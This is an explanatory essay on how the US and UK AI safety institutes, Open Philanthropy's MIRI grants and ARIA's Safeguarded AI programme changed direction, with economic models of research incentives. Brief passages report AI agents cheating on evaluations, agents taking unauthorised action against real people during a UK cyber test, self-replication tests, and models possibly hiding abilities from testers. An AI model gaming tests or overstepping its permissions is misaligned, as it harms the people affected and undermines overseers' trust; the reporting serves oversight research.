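Governments as well as companies test the strongest AI models. In November 2023, around the first international summit on AI safety, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test models from outside the companies that build them. Both institutes still exist, but since early 2025 their governments have changed their names and instructions. Any redirection of their work would therefore show in what they test, publish and fund.

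### What the institutes were founded to do

The British government gave its institute a remit ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely event of people losing control of AI altogether.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had judged DARPA's speech recognition tests. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. The strategy the institute published the next month was based on the idea that people would benefit from AI only if it was safe. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for its first year.

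Neither institute could block a release, so both relied on companies to give them access to models. In late 2024 they jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST also set up a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations to advise it on measuring AI safety.

### From safety to innovation in Washington

In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, NIST sent consortium members a new version of their research agreement. Wired reported that the skills NIST expected of members no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". NIST also removed work on labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of "human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

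The new wording is good evidence of what officials wanted but weak evidence that research changed. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or results, so it is hard to tell what the members were doing before the wording changed.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. The centre's task list has barely changed since then. The current version, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it the industry's main point of contact in government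 and tells it to:

- write guidelines for making AI systems more secure, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- test models, by agreement with their developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and seek American dominance of international standards.

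The word "demonstrable" could exclude a lot of safety research. Nobody can yet demonstrate how a system much smarter than people would behave, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to work on. But some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers has already appeared in tests, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

Political content also stayed on the agenda, at least when it came from an adversary. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, measured how often the company's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

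In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. A NIST official said the change was meant to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". It followed a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan that the consortium help develop measurement methods that "promote the development of AI".

By then the consortium had about 280 members, and NIST divided their work among six groups, including one on chemical and biological security, one on risks and impacts, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The agreement of March 2025 had asked for work on ideological bias. The last group's title could cover that or racial discrimination, such as software that turns down job applicants because of their race.

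By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change may mean very little. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order had required the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the centre had probably not acquired a mission to build or control superintelligence.

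### Classified testing

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept testing models. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced new agreements with AI companies and said the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. It also said that developers often gave models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models were able to do.

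On 2 June, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the most sensitive part of this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Section 3 directed them to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST had only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce. Companies could volunteer to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before a wider release.

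The administration opened the order by saying that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It therefore presented the new tests as compatible with its support for industry. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that few people would object to the individual cybersecurity measures, but criticized how little the public would be able to see.

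The order changed who judges success. Previously, NIST scientists could publish their methods and results, so outsiders could check them. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments, even with AI developers and researchers.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work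 that CAISI already did.

A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network might help attackers. That is a good reason to leave out the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold the overall score.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they were insecure. He supported the NSA's involvement, and his case for more openness relied mostly on the administration's own priorities, with little argument about keeping AI under control.

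He was not alone. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI, though a company might well prefer a civilian tester it already knows to a classified one.

### What the centre has published since

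In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This is too strong. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported pause, and two more assessments followed. These are the main assessments of particular models that the American institute has published under its different names:

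| Published | Institute | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI Safety Institute, with the UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Institute, with the UK | o1 | United States |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | CAISI, with the UK | Kimi K3 | China |
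| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | China |

The centre's full reports switched from American to Chinese models in 2025, well before it was told in June 2026 to pause publication, so the pause can't explain the switch. Later reports include American models only for comparison. GLM-5.2, for example, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The centre's instruction to assess the state of international AI competition explains the change better, as does American companies' wish to avoid bad publicity, though neither would have prevented the centre from publishing full reports on both countries' models.

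The joint report with Britain on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a good idea of what the centre now measures. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these average results:

| Model | Steps completed, out of 32 |
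|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| The most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

A security official would learn from this that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly defended company if someone gave it a way in, and an official concerned with competition would learn that China was behind. The testers had disabled safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, a result that would have interested the old Safety Institute just as much.

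The centre has kept up other work too. NIST's list of its recent publications includes practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, before CAISI existed. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

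Scale tested about 30 models on questions that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Models often recognised that a question was risky but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The project was meant to serve national security, but its findings on whether models act on their own assessment of harm would also interest safety researchers.

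### Money and managers

The centre still gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. That is about what the Safety Institute started with, and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The American government has therefore changed the institute's instructions several times without changing its budget much.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. An institute that changes directors this often would have trouble finishing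 a long research programme under any mandate.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a sponsor who takes more interest in research usually also wants more say in it.

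The public also can't see the rules for the new tests, and outsiders can't judge how good the classified tests are. The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

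### What Britain dropped and what it kept

Britain's government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, a month before the American consortium's agreement changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team working on crime with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The new priorities did not include misinformation, which had been among the institute's founding aims.

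Kyle gave two reasons: to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them and to help the economy grow. He also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. His objection has merit because biased software can harm people even when no criminal or foreign government is involved, so a security institute has no obvious reason to look for it.

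Kyle has mostly kept his promise. The institute had mainly tested for dangerous capabilities from the start, and the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its work since November 2023 as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety". The institute had named bias as an aim but had not built a large programme around it, so there was less to cut than the announcement suggested.

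Some of the research that followed would have fitted the institute's old name. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without permission. In December its researchers and their colleagues published a study in Science in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is research on misinformation, a subject the institute's list of priorities had left out.

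Work with companies grew too. UK AISI describes a partnership with Google DeepMind on three topics, of which only the first looks much like security: monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, the emotional side of people's relationships with AI, and AI's effects on the economy.

The largest addition was money for alignment, one of the hardest problems in safety research, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In July 2025, after the British government had taken "safety" out of the institute's name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. By February 2026, OpenAI and others had helped increase the fund to £27 million, and it had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

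UK AISI also kept publishing results about American models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said this had made other countries keen to learn from the institute. In a later analysis, UK AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 represented two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Public government assessments of the strongest American models were easier to get from the British government than from the American one.

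UK AISI has also published embarrassing findings about its own work. In an incident report, it disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The test was meant to measure what an attacker could do with a model, but it also produced evidence about what a model may do without being told to.

Judging by its outputs, Britain's institute was redirected much less than the government's announcement implied. The American institute changed more. Its public reports shifted from American models to Chinese ones, and another part of government took charge of the most sensitive tests.

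### Products, security and what falls between them

The new mandates contain two tests that people often confuse. A near-term product test favours research that helps companies sell AI, or customers adopt it, within a few years. A security test favours research that helps a government protect itself from enemies and criminals. Lutnick's talk of innovation, the help with voluntary standards and the consortium's new aims mainly reflect the product test. The British institute's new name and the American order on classified testing mainly reflect the security test, while the comparisons of Chinese models with American ones serve both.

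Here is how each test would probably rate some kinds of research:

| Research | Product test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping outsiders from hijacking AI agents | Useful, because customers want agents that obey them | Useful |
| Measuring help with chemical weapons | Little use to most customers | Very useful |
| Finding bias in hiring software | Useful if buyers fear lawsuits | Almost irrelevant |
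| Controlling systems smarter than people | Little use yet | Useful only if the sponsor counts the AI itself as a threat |

The last row accounts for much of the difference between the two countries. The British institute treats losing control of AI as a security problem, so alignment research passes its test. The American centre's list is limited to demonstrable risks and gives adversaries, weapons and hackers as examples. Loss of control could fit on that list, especially after the incidents of 2026, but staff would have to argue for including it.

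Staff who want to make that case can describe safety work in terms of either test. A report from NIST (2026) on monitoring AI systems after their release, based on three CAISI workshops, calls for field studies and better incident tracking, and presents such work as "supporting confident AI adoption". The research would be worth doing whether that description is sincere or is relabelling of the kind DARPA's officials practised in 1970.

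The product test and the security test conflict most over publication. Companies can't use a voluntary standard they can't read, so a product test usually requires open results, whereas a security test often requires secrecy. CAISI's 2025 mandate included both. The instruction to stop publishing partly put the security test ahead of the product test, which is why Budd could support the NSA's work and still object to the instruction.

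Secrecy also harms safety research in a way that neither test measures. If the NSA finds that a model hides its abilities during testing, it can warn the company and perhaps delay the release. But university researchers who might have found the cause would never hear about the problem.

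## Safety sponsors with no product to sell

Charities and public research agencies need a success criterion to choose between safety research projects, even though they earn nothing from the research and could in principle fund it for as long as the researchers like. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave a small research institute a third of the money it could have used. In 2025 the British agency ARIA stopped an £18 million competition without choosing a winner.

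### What MIRI was trying to work out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 under another name and for years mostly wrote about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it turned to mathematics. Much of its work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements you could prove or disprove with enough time.

The millionth digit of pi can be calculated, so ordinary probability theory gives the right digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. Someone who hasn't done the calculation can't use those probabilities, and would sensibly give each digit 10 percent. A program that reasons about other programs, or about itself, has the same difficulty.

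MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016), explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI* that two MIRI papers each gave half an answer to how to assign probabilities to claims such as "the digit is 3". One method respected logic, so it would never give "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 5" probabilities that added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing enough digits it would treat 3 and 5 as equally likely. The obvious ways of doing these two things were incompatible, but MIRI then found a way to do both, which it called logical induction.

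### How Open Philanthropy judged the work

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent the two papers on logical uncertainty, an unfinished draft, a paper on software that reasons about its own proofs, and logical induction, which it had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked eight anonymous academics, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, whether the results in MIRI's written work were new, how hard they were to get and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. It left the question of AI risk to four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive. A staff member, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In Weinberg's terms, the academics applied internal criteria and the advisers mainly external ones.

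The reviews of the paper on proofs show how much a paper's technical quality and its value as safety research could differ. The paper concerns software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Each version must be able to do the same for its successor, but Kurt Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about its own reliability. MIRI's researchers had developed a working method for a chain of such proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the academic reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One adviser was impressed too, but expected future AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and felt "really unexcited about this as safety research".

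Most of the other work did worse on both tests. The reviewers generally found it unimpressive, though they disagreed about the draft. The advisers compared the total output with what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave something because its assessment of MIRI might be wrong, because few other funders would support such unusual work, and because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right goals. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

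The review was thorough, but it may have been a little hard on MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid judging anything Christiano had helped with. MIRI (2016) also noted that all four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research related to that paper, so the advisers were assessing a rival to their own agenda. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favourable of the four.

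### What MIRI's theory was for

Soares accepted many of the criticisms and agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was very compelling alone. But when a reviewer complained that an algorithm would take impossibly long to run, Soares replied that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". Engineers use probability theory to understand how machine learning systems handle evidence, and he wanted a similar theory for reasoning about programs and mathematics. It might help people understand how an AI smarter than themselves was thinking, though he did not expect such an AI to be based on logic.

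He thought the real disagreement was that MIRI was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI people built first.

The success of deep learning since 2016 counts against that hope, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can make deep learning systems safe without better theory. The troubles companies now have with their strongest models don't settle it either, because nobody knows whether MIRI's theory would have helped.

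Before the reviews, Soares estimated a 60 percent chance that outside reviewers would find one of the papers "meh" and a 20 percent chance that they would find it "good". His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that the most useful ideas would have simple cores, and that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." Yudkowsky may well be right, but many useless ideas are also simple, so a sponsor who accepts his argument has to trust the researchers' taste or wait many years for a track record.

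### Why the grant grew

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, most of the annual sum it had turned down in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

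Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that reasons like this can pay for work it expects to fail. For instance, a project with a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $100 million is worth spending $5 million on. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further $2.65 million for MIRI over two years.

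MIRI thought the work was an important step and the funder's advisers mostly didn't, but this disagreement is weak evidence of redirection. Open Philanthropy had never funded MIRI before, so it had no grant to cancel, and its doubts mainly left MIRI with less money to grow for about a year. MIRI had started a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, in May 2016, before the grant. Open Philanthropy said that good results from this agenda could help win a renewal, which gave MIRI a reason to shift toward it. However, the larger grant was won by logical induction, which came from the old agenda.

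### A gatekeeper for AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also relies on mathematics, but with £59 million and a more practical aim. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, objected that tests can reveal a fault in an AI model but can't show that it has none, because users will always try things the testers didn't. He wanted a guarantee of this form:

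for every situation in an agreed range, chance of an unsafe outcome ≤ p

To get one for, say, a power grid, people would work with AI as follows:

1. Experts and AI models write a mathematical model of the grid and everything relevant around it, and people audit it.
2. They write down what counts as safe. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
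3. A powerful AI model helps to produce a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets this standard.
4. A much simpler program, which people can verify by hand, checks the proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy.
5. In some versions, the system also checks each action before the controller takes it. If the check fails or takes too long, a backup controller brings the grid back to a safe state.

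Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its weak point is the model of the world, because a proof about a modelled grid does not protect against something the experts left out of the model. The plan therefore included monitoring the real grid for signs that it was departing from the model.

ARIA had nothing to sell, but Dalrymple still set an economic test. He wanted a demonstration in at least one field where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds, because a safe system protects nobody if people prefer a more useful unsafe one. He also had an international agreement in mind. In a simplified model, he calculated that rival countries or companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only with safety guarantees, if developing those guarantees took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's value along the way.

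### The £18 million competition

The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For machine learning, ARIA planned to pay a single non-profit organisation £18 million to adapt frontier models to the work. In April 2025, ARIA's call for preliminary proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full applications. By then, ARIA had already relaxed the standard of proof and would consider estimates that became reliable only as computing power increased, as well as formal proofs.

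For its June 2025 *Safeguarded AI* call, ARIA accepted applications of up to 50 pages, with most pages on governance and security, and required applicants to secure at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only through a separate non-profit. ARIA set these strict rules because the capabilities it was funding could be dangerous if misused.

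Near the 1 October deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled the reply: "What if we just stop it right now?" He hadn't realised this was possible, and "quickly agreed". The chief executive also approved the decision to stop.

Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed the same thing. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA had already considered this possibility. It had asked applicants to account for general progress in AI when forecasting their results, and had warned in April that it might fund no one.

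### Whether events had overtaken the plan

ARIA's decision looks more like a response to changed circumstances than a mismatch between sponsor and researcher. Dalrymple had designed the programme and believed in it, and he used his own test when he decided to stop this part, so the sponsor was not imposing its criterion on an unwilling researcher.

His forecast was also reasonable. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme (May 2026), cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program by itself. The experimenters estimated that this would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

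But the forecast fits some of the team's work better than the rest. AI companies have good reasons to make their models better at writing code and proofs, but less reason to teach them to build auditable models of an epidemic with all the uncertainties marked. And better AI models would not create the secure, independent non-profit that ARIA had wanted to run the research. By dropping the team, ARIA left the development of these abilities largely to companies that don't have to meet its conditions.

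Weak applications could also be part of the explanation. In 2024 Dalrymple said he was still trying to work out whether strong enough candidates would come forward in Britain. He didn't blame the applicants afterwards, though a funder would gain little by doing so publicly.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her thesis differs from his in four main ways:

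| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to verify | AI controllers for physical systems | Software first, then hardware, controllers and scientific models |
| Machine learning | A dedicated team, later budgeted at £18 million | No team, with the £18 million going to tools |
| First applications | Candidates such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
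| Wider hope | Agreement to use frontier AI only with guarantees | A society that can better withstand the risks of AI |

Ammann still wants much of the original mathematics, including models of the world, safety specifications and proofs that a simple program can check, and still hopes to apply it to power grids eventually. The political plan changed more, because she thinks timely international consensus on the gatekeeper has become "less likely". Dalrymple goes further and no longer finds global coordination on the safe use of AI plausible, according to a summary of his July interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026).

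ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a related reason for moving away from physical systems. The original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. A safer way of using a dangerous model does much less to reduce the danger if anyone can also use that model through an ordinary chat window.

Dalrymple also said that "we need to make an impact sooner" because AI might change society earlier than he had thought, and that software gives quicker feedback than physical infrastructure. His leading idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, to protect systems such as water supplies and air traffic control. A DARPA programme had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers, including on a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, which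 may have made cybersecurity a more attractive choice.

On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now offers money for verified security software, which teams build in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break it. This is close to a near-term product test, since ARIA wants something people can use within a couple of years, but ARIA is in a hurry because of a forecast about AI, not because it needs revenue. Open Philanthropy's advisers had similarly relied on a forecast when they gave MIRI's work a lower rating for a world in which deep learning succeeded within 20 years. A sponsor that expects powerful AI soon will tend to prefer research that produces results soon, whether or not the sponsor sells anything.

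### The teams that lost out

The applicants had the most obvious grievance. Some had spent months designing an organisation and asking donors for millions of pounds before ARIA cancelled the contest around the deadline, though those with preliminary grants had been paid for their time. Few of the applicants' views are on the public record, and those who may want ARIA funding again have a reason to keep quiet. The claim that everyone agreed quickly comes only from ARIA, which made the decision.

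ARIA's list of projects funded under *Safeguarded AI* includes 22 teams working on theory. In November 2025, about 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh. The mathematician John Baez, who knew several of them, wrote on his blog Azimuth, in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that all but a few teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. Baez wasn't a grantee and apologised for any errors. When ARIA later changed directors, it said that contracts, funding and objectives for the tools would stay the same.

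If both accounts are right, most of these teams kept their income but lost their influence on the final product, though some may have been delighted with that. The narrowing may also have had little to do with frontier models, since Baez said that combining so many different mathematical systems into one would have been "a huge job".

The teams working on applications have a better claim that a change of criterion redirected their research. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people about supply chains for medicines, modelled those supply chains mathematically and found industrial partners. ARIA let such projects finish and considered extending a few, but it cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems. Under the 2024 plan, ARIA would have chosen two to four applications to develop fully, and a supply chain for medicines was the kind it wanted. ARIA had decided that cybersecurity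 was more urgent, although progress in AI hadn't solved the supply chain problem or made it less valuable to solve.

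## How far sponsors' criteria move research

A single case, such as ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, is weak evidence of how strongly researchers usually respond to a sponsor's criterion. Economists have built formal models of this response, and others have measured how scientists react to different kinds of grant, mostly in biomedicine. For AI, the only measurements are counts of publications.

### A reward for one task out of two

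*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect what it didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker has two tasks. The employer values both but can measure only one. The worker will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided, but finds extra hours increasingly unpleasant.

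Suppose, for example, that a safety researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week. Her manager can measure her work on raising a model's score on a safety test, but not her search for dangers the test misses. The company gets

value = $100 × √(hours on the test × hours on other dangers)

On a fixed salary, the employee follows the manager's wishes and spends 20 hours on the test and 20 on other dangers, which is worth $2,000. The manager then offers a bonus of $2 for each hour's worth of progress on the test. Moving an hour to the test now earns her $2 for no extra work, so she moves all 20. If each hour of overtime bothers her by $1 more than the last, she also works two extra hours. She then spends 42 hours on the test and none on other dangers, and the company pays $84 in bonuses for work that is worth nothing by the formula.

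Even a one-cent bonus would have drawn all the worker's effort away from the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, even if the employer has a good measure of the other task.

The result is this extreme because the researcher doesn't care which task she does. Suppose instead she enjoys looking for other dangers. The first hour is worth about $20 to her, each further hour is worth $1 less, and she gets no pleasure from the test. With no bonus, she spends 20 hours on other dangers. A $2 bonus reduces this to 18 hours, a $10 bonus to 10, and a $20 bonus to none. The effect of a sponsor's measure depends heavily on how much researchers care about the work it leaves out.

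Rewarding one task can help another if doing the first makes the second easier. This was partly true of research on human feedback when the same training made chatbots both more useful and better behaved.

When tasks compete for a worker's attention, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting them into separate jobs, with strong incentives for the work that is easy to measure and a salary for the rest. This is a decent argument for separate long-term safety teams. But the employer in their model wants both kinds of work done and only has trouble measuring them. If managers doubt that the harder-to-measure work is worth paying for, a separate team may just be easier to cut.

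### Freedom early, direction late

A sponsor can also influence research by deciding who chooses the approach. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models a new product that must pass through a series of research stages and is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage, scientists can take a practical approach, which may lead to the next stage, or an alternative that they may find more interesting. A university lets them choose, while a company makes them take the practical approach and has to pay them more because they value the choice.

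The wages in one of the paper's examples are $100,000 a year at a university and $200,000 at a company. Suppose that scientists left to themselves would take the practical approach 80 percent of the time. Its expected value is the chance that it works multiplied by what reaching the next stage is worth. The gain from hiring one scientist is then

university: 0.8 × expected value − $100,000

company: expected value − $200,000

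| Expected value of the practical approach | Gain at a university | Gain at a company |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 million | $700,000 | $800,000 |
| $10 million | $7.9 million | $9.8 million |

Early stages tend to be near the top of the table because so much can still go wrong. If a drug would be worth $10 billion after passing every stage, but has only a one in a thousand chance of passing the nine stages after the first, passing the first is worth about $10 million. At the last stage, the difference in wages is trivial compared with the cost of a scientist straying from the project.

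In another of the paper's examples, a research line has eight stages and the best plan is to leave the first three to universities. If a company takes over after the first stage instead, the chance of ever getting a product falls from 7.8 to 4.4 percent, because the company finds it worth hiring only about two scientists for the second stage. The example favors universities by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing.

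A company may also drop the more valuable of two projects. Suppose its idea could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a basic one five stages away. The basic project might be the better investment at university wages but lose money at the company's higher wages, so the company would put everyone on the applied one.

The argument is weakest on the size of the wage gap. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which found that scientists gave up roughly 20 to 30 percent of their salary for more freedom. If the company in the table had to pay only 25 percent more than the university, the university would at no stage be both the better choice and worth its wages. Aghion and colleagues reply that such studies miss the scientists who would never consider a company job, and that companies also have to pay supervisors. Both points are reasonable,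 but nobody has shown that they make the gap large enough.

The model also omits, by design, benefits to anyone except the product's owner. Much safety research would mainly benefit other people, so a company might have little reason to fund even the last stage of that research.

### The price of a new topic

If scientists care a lot about what they work on, moving them to a new topic should be expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this cost at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic biomedical research. Applicants usually propose their own topics, but the NIH sometimes sets aside money for a particular subject and invites applications.

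Kyle Myers used software to compare the text of each invitation to apply for funding with each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Of the 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with an invitation, about one in 1,800 led to an application. A closer match and more available money each made scientists more likely to apply, so Myers could calculate how much extra money would make up for a worse match.

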